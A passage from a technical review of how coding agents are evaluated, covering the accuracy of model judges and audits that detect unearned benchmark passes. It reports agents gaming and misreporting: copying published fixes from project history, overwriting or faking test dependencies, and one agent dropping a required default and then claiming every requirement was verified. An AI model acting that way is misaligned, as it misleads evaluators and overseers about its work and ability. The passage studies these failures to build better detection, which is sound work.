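The comparison favours the verifier in two ways. First, Wei and colleagues had already repaired faults in the verifiers that a model evaluator found on separate calibration runs. Even before the repairs, though, the verifier agreed with the annotators on 85.2% of the 120 tasks (about 102), more than the judge did. Second, they excluded 17 tasks that code could not fully check. In a diagram, for instance, code can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly joins the right two boxes. A judge that looks at the picture might do better.

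Coding agents are usually easier to judge, because code and command output are text. But a model judge lacks information it needs when it receives only a diff and the outcome depends on a database, a configuration file or a running service.

### Telling a correct change from an incorrect one

A model judge can still be wrong even when it has access to the code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to review finished implementations, and the models were right 53% of the time.

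The implementations came from BOBA-Bench, in which an agent handles 20 successive requests on the same Python project. Hidden tests grade each step, but the agent never receives the results. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 incorrect implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. Reviewers could write and run tests, with up to 60 model calls per review.

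To separate accuracy from strictness, they used Youden's *J*:

*J* = (share of incorrect code rejected) + (share of correct code accepted) − 1.

A perfect reviewer has a *J* of 1, while one that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by coin flip has a *J* of 0. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, a reviewer's accuracy is (1 + *J*)/2, so the best reviewer's *J* of 0.15 means it was right about 58% of the time.

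| Reviewer | Incorrect code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

The models differed far more in strictness than in accuracy. At these rates, if 10 out of 100 changes were wrong, Opus 5.5 would reject about two of the wrong changes and seven of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would reject six of the wrong changes and about 53 of the correct ones. Most of the changes each model rejected would be correct, so neither model's rejections would be much use as a grade.

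Being able to run tests made little difference. Reviewers wrote tests that exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points. Even with Opus 5.5's tests, the incorrect version failed and the correct version passed in only 12.8% of pairs. A reviewer that misreads the request will repeat the mistake in its tests.

The three GPT reviewers also favored their own work, accepting 68% to 82% of their own incorrect implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Explyt's judges had shown a similar preference in close comparisons between agents. The GPT reviewers did this even though the author's name was hidden, perhaps because a model is more likely to accept an approach it would use itself.

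These cases were unusually hard because the agents had already submitted the incorrect implementations as finished, usually after running their own tests, so the most obvious mistakes were gone. A judge would presumably do better on a random sample of agents' work. The hidden tests may also have been wrong in places, since a model wrote the task descriptions from the tests and no person reviewed them. Some "incorrect" code may only have lacked a detail that the description left out. Such omissions cannot easily explain why the strict reviewers rejected about half of the code that passed.

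When a reviewer misses a mistake, later work that depends on it is more likely to fail. In BOBA-Bench, a request was about twice as likely to fail if the agent had to build on a broken state. When the earlier code was correct, it hardly mattered whether people or agents had written it. Agents completed 51% of the chains of requests on average. This rose to 59% when they were told once after each failed request that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair the code. None of the ten models was a reliable enough reviewer to provide this feedback itself.

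### Does the verdict rest on evidence?

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests judges of code on 5,352 pairs of good and bad responses to tasks in writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests. Every judge it compared across benchmarks was substantially less accurate on these pairs than on earlier benchmarks.

*When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested whether small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, could choose between a correct solution and a subtly faulty one. Accuracy was 94.3% on easy problems, 75.0% on medium ones and 45.1% on hard ones, or 73.4% overall. Larger models would probably do better, but a judge that performs well on simple exercises may be no better than guessing on harder problems.

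Aly and colleagues focused mainly on MARCH, a system that divides the judge's work among three agents. A solver forms an opinion about a solution, a proposer turns that opinion into a list of small claims, and a checker tests each claim without seeing the solver's reasoning. MARCH then picks the solution with more claims that pass. Yu describes another system that divides the work, in which several models debate the quality of a response. The debate improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% on open-ended questions and dialogue.

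MARCH judged 20.7% of code comparisons correctly, compared with 73.4% when the same models were asked directly. It declared most comparisons a tie, and in 76.6% of them its questions were the same for both solutions. If both functions return a list, for example, a question about whether they do cannot help the judge choose between them. The checker also agreed with 80.7% of the claims it received.

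Aly and colleagues conclude that evidence must be independent of the answer under review and must differ between the two candidates. Without independence, the checker will simply reread the answer and agree with it. A system that compares answers with retrieved documents usually has evidence that differs between candidates, but a judge of code often has only the problem and the code to consult.

They then had MARCH withhold a verdict whenever its questions about the two solutions were identical. It gave verdicts on about half of the comparisons, and 36.9% of those were right. These figures imply that it had been right on only about 4% of the comparisons it now skipped. MARCH was still much less accurate than asking one model directly, but the check requires no known correct answers and no extra model calls. An evaluator could apply it to other judges that work from lists of claims.

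### Reviewing the changes or the whole trajectory

A reviewer can be useful to an agent even if its verdicts are unreliable as grades. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways to check an agent's work before it finishes. Some added instructions or reminders, some made the agent recheck its own work, and four used a separate critic. The critic was a cheaper model that started with no memory of the work. It could run checks in the agent's environment but not change anything, and it sent its findings back for the agent to fix.

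Seven coding models worked on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified. Making an agent recheck its own work sometimes helped, but sending it back to keep working raised costs by roughly 50% to 75%. Critics improved average accuracy by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points and raised costs by at most 25%.

In one case, an agent had written a pattern for finding dates in log files and declared it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed the pattern. In another, the critic found that an agent's Python translation of a COBOL program wrote a minus sign where the original would have left it out.

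Half of the critic designs received only the task and the agent's changes, and the other half also received the trajectory. On the two coding benchmarks, some critics started from the task's requirements, and others also used the agent's claims as a guide. For VisualBench, a set of 18 visual and interactive tasks, experts compared the results with work done without a critic. VisualBench scores are net preferences, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

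| Benchmark and type of review | Changes only | With trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, guided by the task | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, guided by claims too | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, guided by the task | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, guided by claims too | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| VisualBench, visual inspection optional | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| VisualBench, visual inspection required | +23.8 | +21.6 |

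Reviewing only the changes worked better on VisualBench, reviewing the trajectory worked better on Terminal-Bench, and the results on SWE-bench were mixed. With so few tasks, differences of two or three points could be chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend reviewing only the changes by default, partly because reviewing the trajectory made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding benchmarks. This is sensible if the goal is better code at a reasonable price.

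The experiment does not justify hiding the trajectory from a judge that grades behaviour. It measured how much the finished work improved after repair, not how often the critic's verdicts were right. It also did not test the critic on conduct that a diff cannot show, such as whether the agent had waited for approval.

The difference between feedback and grading also helps reconcile these gains with the poor reviews in BOBA-Bench. An agent can investigate a critic's complaint and ignore it if it is mistaken. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly told agents that correct work had failed, the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. A false alarm given as feedback wastes some time, but if a benchmark uses the same complaint as a grade, correct work loses credit.

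### Leaving the decision to a solver

In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to limit how much a model has to judge. They argue that models can answer small factual questions but often fail when they must track several conditions at once. In their system, a model breaks the user's request into facts to look up and rules the facts must satisfy. A parser reads what facts it can from structured data, and the model extracts the rest. The system then writes the rules in Dafny, and the Z3 solver decides whether the facts satisfy all of them.

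In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if the trip involves a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on March 16 and a hotel for $300 from March 15. FormalJudge checks two rules:

- total cost ≤ budget, which holds because 750 ≤ 800;
- if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date, which fails because March 15 is before March 16.

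The run therefore fails, although a model that read the whole record might have missed the one-day difference.

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on runs by seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The plain judge read the record and gave a verdict, while another version could write and run Python checks. These are the average accuracies across the seven models:

| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge with Python | FormalJudge |
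|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (users' constraints in everyday tasks) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge made small judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter model as judge, it detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent with over 90% accuracy.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the vote of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 itself, rather than with people. Errors that all three share would not show up in the figures. None of the benchmarks tests coding.

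Formal proof may also account for little of the gain. FormalJudge applies its rules to the facts of one run. Once the system has extracted the trip's cost ($750) and the budget ($800), a line of Python gives the same answer as Z3. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny proves properties for all inputs, whereas a Python script checks only specific executions, but that difference matters little when there is only one run to check. FormalJudge's advantage over the judge with Python more likely comes from breaking the request into small questions, which doesn't require a solver.

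The model's translation is the remaining weak point, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the errors they analysed arose when the model turned the request into rules or extracted facts from the record. In their own example, the user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the rule requires only that it start no earlier. A booking from March 18 would satisfy the rule and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Z3 would correctly confirm that the booking obeys the rule, even though the rule is wrong. Dafny similarly accepts code that meets a vacuous specification.

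Newer models still have difficulty translating written specifications into working checks. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Opus 5, on 291 specifications, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of them. Checks raised false alarms when they demanded more than the specification did. Most of the violations that the checks missed stayed undetected even when the researchers supplied scenarios known to expose them, so the agents' main difficulty was stating what counted as a violation.

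With coding agents, the approach seems most promising for rules about procedure. In Explyt's Klaw scenario, the user wanted the agent to stop for approval at certain points. A parser can find the agent's first edit and the user's reply, and a fixed rule can require the edit to come after the reply. The model only has to decide whether the reply was an approval, a question narrow enough that a person can quickly check the answer.

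### Questions for a judge, and questions to avoid

Judges are most useful when the answer is in the material they receive and they don't have to predict how code will behave. For example, a judge can check whether the agent mentioned the two failing tests in its closing message, whether the documentation covers the new option, or whether the agent kept resending a command even though the error message showed what was wrong. In each case, the judge can quote the relevant lines, and a reader can confirm the answer in a few seconds. The 2024 agent judge did well on requirements of roughly this kind.

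A model judge is much less suited to deciding whether plausible code contains a subtle bug, or whether a program's hidden state is right when the judge sees only screenshots or a diff. Asking it to judge small differences in quality is also risky, especially when one candidate comes from its own model family. Broad ratings, such as VeriBench's scores for how well theorems match a reference, are hard to confirm even when the judge has all the material.

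Some questions fall in between. A judge asked "Are these tests any good?" may give only an overall impression, and Explyt's judge gave the shallow Klaw tests full marks. A narrower question is "Which of these tests would still pass if the function returned the wrong permissions?", which an evaluator can answer by changing the function and running the tests.

Before relying on a model judge for a question, an evaluator can test it on matched pairs of runs, one correct and one incorrect in that respect, and count how often it judges both correctly. Overall accuracy is less informative because a judge that approves everything scores well whenever most of the work is correct.

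## How can evaluators tell whether an agent earned its pass?

Suppose an agent receives an old bug report, finds the project's published fix and submits a copy. The code is correct, so it passes fair tests, and a reviewer who reads only the diff will approve it. But the run provides no evidence that the agent could fix a bug nobody has fixed before, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

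An unearned pass is full credit without a genuine solution. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI audited 3,810 passing runs to measure the share of passes that were unearned, which they call the "integrity gap". An evaluator who finds an unearned pass has to work out whether the grader was too weak or the agent deliberately exploited it, because the two problems need different fixes.

### Weak graders and deliberate exploitation

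A weak grader gives credit to honest work that is wrong or incomplete. In one run from Scale AI's study, an agent wrote seven requested tests in a new file, although the scoring criteria required an existing one. The tests worked, and the record shows no sign that the agent tried to mislead anyone.

An agent can deliberately exploit an evaluation by obtaining leaked answers, influencing the grader or the files it relies on, writing code that works only for the grader's inputs, or misrepresenting its work. In a task from the Flipt project, for example, a version field had to default to "1.0". The agent added the default, saw existing tests fail, removed the default and reported that it had verified every requirement. The grader was weak here too, because the benchmark's tests never checked the default, but Luo and colleagues count the run as exploitation because the agent knew it had not met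 the requirement.

An evaluator can show that submitted code is wrong by running it, without establishing anyone's intent. Every refutation in *TestJack* comes with a test that anyone can repeat. Writing these tests is expensive, but agents often make the same mistakes on a task, so the system can audit a random sample of runs and apply the resulting tests to all the others. On three of its benchmarks, this shortcut found 72.4% of the refutations at 15.4% of the cost. These tests can't detect a copied fix, because the copy behaves correctly. To detect copying, the evaluator needs a record of how the agent arrived at its answer.

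A task can be exploitable without any agent having exploited it. Rajan asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, an attacker got wrong patches past the tests of 9 out of 112 tasks (8%), but a model that reviewed 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard judged 12 wrong (0.9%).

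### Scale AI's audit, step by step

Luo and colleagues examine only runs that received full credit. Each one goes through these stages:

1. **Scan.** A program searches the trajectory for signs that the agent consulted the project's version history, contacted outside hosts or touched files the grader depends on. If the agent looked at the history, the program also compares what it saw with what it submitted.
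2. **Primary judge.** A model reads the trajectory, the scan's flags, the grader's output and the submission. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned or an unearned violation. The default is legitimate, so the judge needs evidence for either of the other labels.
3. **Opposed judge.** A second model argues the other side. If the primary judge called the pass legitimate, the second looks for a violation without knowing the first verdict. If the primary judge called it unearned, the second receives the verdict and the reasons for it, and tests whether the evidence holds up.
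4. **Escalation.** If the two judges disagree, a different model decides. Disagreements changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

The scan only suggests where the judges should look, and both judges review every run, including those with no flags. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, instead uses simple rules to select suspicious runs and a model judge to remove the false positives. This needs far fewer model calls, but no judge sees an exploit that the rules missed.

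The opposed judge is less independent when it reviews an accusation than when it reviews a legitimate pass, because it has read the primary judge's reasons for the accusation and may be more likely to agree with them.

A violation requires direct evidence of three things:

- **Mechanism.** The agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation in some concrete way, or deliberately misrepresented its work.
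- **Intent.** The agent knowingly chose to do so, unless the act is deceptive by nature.
- **Grade relevance.** The act affected, or was meant to affect, the grading or the submitted answer.

If any of these is missing, the pass can still be unearned, but it is not a violation. For example, a model that retrieves an answer by accident and doesn't use it has not committed a violation.

The middle label covers more than its name suggests, including patches that edit files far outside the task and blocked attempts at exploitation, even if the agent then solved the task honestly. According to the study's catalogue, such edits do not by themselves make a pass unearned, so the integrity gap probably includes some earned passes. The violation rate is the better measure of exploitation. For GPT-5.1 Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, the gap was 29.8%, but only 1.9% of its tasks had a violation.

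### Why the rates rose and then fell

The 3,810 runs came from 29 combinations of a model and a benchmark, across five benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 138 of the 196 cases in which a model committed a violation on a task. On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate was above 13%. Luo and colleagues used the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks have published solutions:

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks passed | Passed tasks in the comparison | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
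|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 66 of 70 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 52 of 70 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 of 70 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 of 104 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 of 104 | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 of 104 | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The study compares each company's models on the same tasks, but the denominators still differ because each model's rate covers only the tasks it passed. If a newer model stops copying the answer to a task and fails it, that task drops out of the model's rate.

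Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks that Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 had both passed, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. Fable 5's violation rate is 73.5% on all 49 tasks and 66.7% on the other 36, so the change in tasks explains only about 7 of the 62 points by which the rate fell from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Counting passes without a violation on all 49 tasks avoids this problem. Fable 5 had 13 such passes, and Fable 5.1 had 32.

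Some of the 13 tasks may have been impossible to pass honestly, because OpenAI considers about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken. Fable 5.1 later solved 99.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version, without access to published fixes.

The models also had different numbers of attempts. Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task, and a task counts against a model if any passing attempt contains a violation. The extra attempts tend to raise Opus 4.7's rate, so the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than the table shows.

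GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 of their tasks, which would be very surprising for an ordinary sample of this benchmark. The sample was probably limited to tasks that both had passed. If so, GPT-6 Astra's eight failures do not show that it is worse at programming.

The greatest uncertainty is what the agents could access. Luo and colleagues analysed stored runs and did not equalise access to the internet or to the projects' version history. Most of the decline came from violations that involved access to reference solutions. Across all five benchmarks, these fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may be less inclined to look for answers, or they may have had fewer answers within reach, so the researchers do not attribute the decline to better alignment. Distinguishing between these explanations would require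 running the old and new models under the same conditions.

### Putting the answers out of reach

Evaluators can check a judge's findings by removing the suspected source of answers and rerunning the benchmark. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain did this for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. A model first audited 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. When Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access except to approved software package sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

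The drop in score confirms, without relying on a judge's opinion, that access to answers had inflated the original result. But the drop is much smaller than the judge's figure of 63% might suggest. Runs that retrieved a fix contributed about 55 of the original 87.1 points, so the score would have fallen to about 32% if Opus 4.8 could have solved none of those tasks without the fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). An unearned pass is therefore poor evidence of an agent's ability, but it does not show that the agent lacks that ability. Some of the 237 passes may still come from fixes the model memorised in training, which no network restriction can prevent.

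Jain also observed more attempts to look for answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Older models seemed less prone to this, since Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point when Cursor closed off access.

A strange pattern of scores can reveal a problem before anyone reads a trajectory. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a model that the AI company Poolside was training. Its SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not. The team became suspicious and traced the improvement to project history that should not have been available.

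Dan and colleagues found that, with network access blocked, some agents that could not download a software component created a fake one outside the submitted patch. The tests then passed in the agent's own environment. The harness now applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and grades it there, where the fake component does not exist. A fake inside the patch would still be present in the fresh copy, so the team also inspects the patches.

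### Repairing a task and auditing it again

When Luo and colleagues confirm a violation, a program identifies the part of the benchmark that allowed it, and the researchers make the smallest change that should block it. They rebuild the task, replay the recorded exploit and check that the reference solution still gets full credit. Finally, they run new attempts and have the same judges review any that pass.

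The new attempts matter because a replay tests only the route that one agent took. The researchers call a repair "route closure" if the recorded exploit no longer works, and "empirical channel closure" if no new attempt reaches the protected information by any route. The second is much stronger, but it still depends on which agents they ran and how many attempts those agents had.

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a repair removed the protected code from the project history, and the exploit failed when replayed. However, a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the team removed that copy, one of four further attempts passed legitimately, and none accessed the protected material.

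Another task asked agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its geometry. Three models had instead retrieved a published description, each from a different website. Blocking those addresses would have left others open, so the repair cut off outside network access. Each model then had three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, after working out the robot's joints from the supplied shapes, and every other attempt failed. That pass is evidence that the task is still solvable. If a repair leaves no honest passes, the researchers describe the task as sealed but not yet validated.

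The full procedure was run on only three tasks from two benchmarks, which is enough to demonstrate it but not to estimate how often repairs succeed.

### A formal model of the path to the score

Scale AI's judges infer what happened mainly from the trajectory. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, instead instrument the system that runs the benchmark. They built a formal model of everything between an agent's action and its score, in order: set-up, the agent's work, handoff of the submission, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs or feedback.

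The model has six structural rules and leaves a seventh question to reviewers:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected material, such as hidden answers |
| Authority | The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader |
| Handoff | Only the declared submission passes from the agent to the grader |
| Source of the score | The reported score comes from the grader's trusted output |
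| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never becomes a pass |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and do not affect later runs |
| Meaning (left to review) | The accepted result shows what the task was meant to show |

The model is written in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time. A program called TLC explores the states the model can reach. In safe configurations, TLC must find no state that breaks a rule. It must also find at least one way for an honest agent to finish, because a model that forbade everything would also satisfy the rules. In unsafe configurations, TLC should produce an example of the violation.

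This is formal verification in the strong sense, but it covers only a formal model of the evaluation process, not the agent's code. Whether a real benchmark keeps its hidden files hidden depends on its permissions and network settings, so BenchShield collects records of these from the host, the system that runs the evaluation and is outside the agent's control.

The analysis has two parts. Before a run, BenchShield examines the task's files and settings and traces how protected information could reach the agent, or how the agent could influence the grader. During the run, the host records show which of those routes, if any, the agent used. BenchShield then gives one of four verdicts:

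- **Checked:** the run satisfied the rules that apply to it.
- **Vector exposed:** the task has an exploitable route, but nothing suggests that the agent used it.
- **Agent violation:** the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is missing or contradictory.

One task shows why evaluators cannot use a structural rule to judge what an agent's actions mean. An agent receives a telecom company's billing records and must work out which ones belong to the same customer. The correct groupings were available online. One agent inferred the groups from the records, and another derived them from the published answers. Both submitted a file in the right format by the permitted route and received full credit. The task allows internet access, so a network connection is not suspicious in itself, and a reviewer has to recognise that the downloaded files contained the answers.

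BenchShield gives such questions to separate model judges and shows each judge only the evidence relevant to its question. Their answers can flag a run but cannot alter the host records. The structural checks need no model and take less than two minutes, while the full analysis costs about $5 to $10 per run.

### What the 69% figure describes

Zheng and colleagues also assembled 456 trajectories from three benchmarks and had three people review each one. They found exploitation in 314 (69%). In the median case, the first attempt at exploitation came 60% of the way through the run, after much legitimate work, so checking only the opening steps or the final answer would probably miss it.

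The 69% applies only to the 456 trajectories the researchers selected, so it is not an estimate of how often agents exploit benchmarks, although the paper says it "confirms the scale of this problem". The researchers chose the trajectories from public runs, required complete records for each, and included exploits that someone had deliberately elicited. Of the 456, 383 came from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. The other 73 came from two benchmarks with over 31,000 runs between them, and 62 of those 73 contained exploitation. Nobody reviewed the rest of those runs in the same way, so the true rate could be far lower than 69%, but we can't tell from the data how much lower.

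Exploitation rates from purpose-built tests are similarly limited because they don't measure how often ordinary tasks contain shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports exploitation in 57.1% of runs on machine-learning tasks, but its designers planted a shortcut in every task, so this rate measures how agents respond when a shortcut is available.

The collection is better suited to studying how exploits work and which safeguards would stop them. For each of the first four rules, running the grader in a separate environment would by itself have removed the exploitable route in 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks. Blocking network access alone would have removed only about 2% of the routes to protected information, because most of these exploits were local. But in Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the public web was the main source of answers, so the right safeguard depends on the benchmark. None of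 the isolation measures helped with failure handling or meaning, which depend on how the grader interprets a result.

### Evidence from the host and from the transcript

To test whether BenchShield can tell an exposed route from a used one, Zheng and colleagues applied it to 144 runs of three kinds. These included honest runs on safe set-ups, which used the benchmarks' own reference solutions, and exploiting runs, which replayed exploits from the collection.

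| Type of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no exposed route | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with an exposed route | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploiting | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of them, which is the reported accuracy of 96%. If the 18 runs without a verdict also count, it was right on 84%. Abstaining is sensible when evidence is missing, but someone would still need to review the one run in eight that got no verdict. BenchShield wrongly flagged three honest agents, but it never certified an exploiting run as "checked", which is probably the most important result for anyone relying on a clean verdict.

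The comparison model received the task description, the trajectory and the outcome, but no host records. It was right only 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the exploiting runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

Host records can add evidence because a transcript may not show which files the grader read or where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues interpret the difference between 96% and 36% as the value of that evidence, but the comparison changes several things at once. The transcript reader worked on a separate sample of runs and answered one broad question, whereas BenchShield used fixed rules and several specialised judges, and could abstain. In two cases that the researchers describe in detail, the run broke no structural rule, and a model judge identified the exploit by reading the submitted work and its edit history.

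An accuracy of 36% is also too low for missing evidence to be the whole explanation, since a judge with no useful information could be right about half the time by guessing. A judge that does consistently worse than that is probably applying a different standard from the people who labelled the runs. For example, BenchShield counts a failed attempt at exploitation as a violation, but a model given a score of zero might reasonably report no violation because the agent gained nothing.

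### Why Scale AI's judges did so much better

Scale AI's judges also worked largely from trajectories, yet they matched the human labels in all 31 cases on which both annotators had agreed. The two results are compatible because the tests were so different:

| | Scale AI's judges | BenchShield's transcript reader |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Trajectory, scan results, grader output and submission | Task description, trajectory and outcome |
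| Procedure | Two opposed judges, with a third model for disagreements | One model, asked three times |
| Does a failed exploit count as a violation? | No | Yes |
| Human labels | Only cases on which two annotators agreed | Labels settled after three annotators' reviews, including disputed cases |
| Result | 31 of 31 matched | 36% accuracy |

The scan gives Scale AI's judges a considerable advantage because it finds the evidence they have to interpret. The most common violation in that study was access to a reference solution, which usually leaves a visible command and its output in the trajectory. The scanning program can then compare that output with the submitted patch. In one case, it found a 78% overlap in the names the two used. Many of the exploits in BenchShield's collection instead involved files or settings that the grader used later, so the transcript might show the attempt without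 showing whether it worked.

Luo and colleagues also made Scale AI's test easier by leaving out the eight trajectories on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Even for clear cases, a score of 31 out of 31 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The annotators also wrote the study, so they presumably interpreted the labels the same way the judges did.

With only one legitimate pass among the 31, the test cannot measure how often the judges wrongly accuse honest agents, a mistake BenchShield's transcript reader often made. The wider results offer some indirect evidence that Scale AI's judges do not accuse agents indiscriminately. They found no violations by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-Bench Pro and at most one per Anthropic model on 295 matched tasks from the tool-use benchmark MCP Atlas.

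Two other studies support the idea that detection depends on how clear the case is. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks with easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files, and found a model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) used deliberately difficult cases. A model generated 517 trajectories, about half of them innocent, with instructions to make the exploits subtle and the innocent runs hard to recognize as innocent. Software engineers checked the labels.

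The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged these trajectories one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score is a macro F1, which averages performance on exploiting and innocent runs, so random guessing would score about 50%. Models had particular trouble with exploits that they could recognise only by understanding the code's purpose. They did better when the group included more innocent runs, presumably because these gave them a better idea of what normal work looks like.

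Evaluators can use this method with little extra work because most benchmarks already run several attempts at each task. It would miss an exploit that every attempt shared, or one whose effect appears only on the host. It is also unknown how much host records help a given judge, because neither Scale AI's study nor BenchShield's tested the same judge on the same runs with and without them.

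## How should the verdicts be combined and reported?

An evaluator may have four or five verdicts on a single run, from sources such as the tests, a model judge, a check on changed files and an audit of the trajectory, but readers of a leaderboard usually want one number per agent. If the tests and the judge both assess whether a patch is correct, a disagreement means one of them is wrong, and combining their verdicts is a statistical problem. But when the tests assess correctness and a maintainer assesses readability, both can be right, and a single score depends on how much the user cares about each quality.

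### Five rules

| Rule | What it assumes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Require every grader to pass the work | Each grader's rejections are reliable | False rejections, which accumulate with each added grader |
| Accept the work if any grader passes it | Each grader's acceptances are reliable | False acceptances, which accumulate in the same way |
| Average the scores | A strength can make up for a weakness, at the chosen weights | Which grader objected, and how serious the objection was |
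| Send disagreements to a stronger reviewer | The graders rarely make the same mistake | Mistakes on which the graders agree |
| Report the scores separately | Readers can weigh them | Whether the same runs passed each grader |

If graders rarely accept wrong work, it is reasonable to accept work that any one of them passes. For example, if a request has two reasonable readings and the evaluator has a thorough test suite for each, passing either suite should be enough.

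Averaging verdicts is risky when one fault can invalidate the rest. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist with ten criteria for valid tasks, and SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, meets eight of them. It fails one of the other two because agents can reach the test files. An agent can overwrite the tests without the password to the archive that holds them, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100%. In principle, Explyt's quality index could also hide a fault this serious, a risk that VeriBench reduces by using a geometric mean.

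Reporting separate scores avoids having to choose weights, but can still mislead. Suppose two agents each pass the tests on 60% of runs and report their work honestly on 60%. One agent may do both on 60% of runs, while the other does both on only 20%. A table of how often each combination of verdicts occurred would show the difference.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent submits 2,000 patches and half of them are right. The tests accept 20% of the wrong patches and reject 5% of the right ones. A model judge accepts 30% of the wrong patches and rejects 10% of the right ones. All these figures are invented.

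Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a wrong patch that passes the tests is no more likely than any other wrong patch to pass the judge. If the evaluator requires both to accept, the error rates are

false acceptance = 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%,

false rejection = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%.

| Rule | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | Accepted patches that are right | Reported pass rate |
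|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20% | 5% | 82.6% | 57.5% |
| Judge alone | 30% | 10% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Both must accept | 6% | 14.5% | 93.4% | 45.8% |
| Either may accept | 44% | 0.5% | 69.3% | 71.8% |
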